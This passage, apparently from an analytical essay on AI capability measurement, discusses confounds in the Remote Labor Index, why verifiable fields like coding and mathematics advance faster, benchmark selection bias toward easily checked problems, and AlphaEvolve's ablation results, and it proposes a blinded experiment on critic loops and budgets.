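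The Remote Labor Index has the same difficulty. Between October 2025 and July 2026 the models, their tools and the critic loop all changed. Claude Fable 5 also had a larger budget, at up to $150 per project compared with $50 for the other models. But it cost more per token, so it may not have done three times as much work.

Checkable fields have other advantages that would each make AI improve faster in them even if every user took the model's first answer. The internet contains an enormous amount of code and mathematics to train on. Developers can use automatic checks as rewards in training. Companies also invest heavily in coding because programmers pay for it.

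The choice of what to measure adds to the problem. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents a benchmark of open problems chosen because solutions are hard to find and easy to check. This is a sensible design, but it leaves progress on problems without such a check largely unrecorded. METR finds that measurement is getting harder even for AI research and development, a field with plenty of automatic tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, November update, 2026).

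AlphaEvolve is a partial exception, because its developers tested its parts separately. Results on matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem got worse when they removed the evolution, so that the models always started from the same initial program, and also when they used only a small language model. Search and model quality both mattered on these tasks, which had excellent evaluators. Someone could now run a similar test on open-ended work by trying Claude Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index's projects with and without the critic, at several budgets, and having the same human evaluators judge all the results without knowing which setup produced them.
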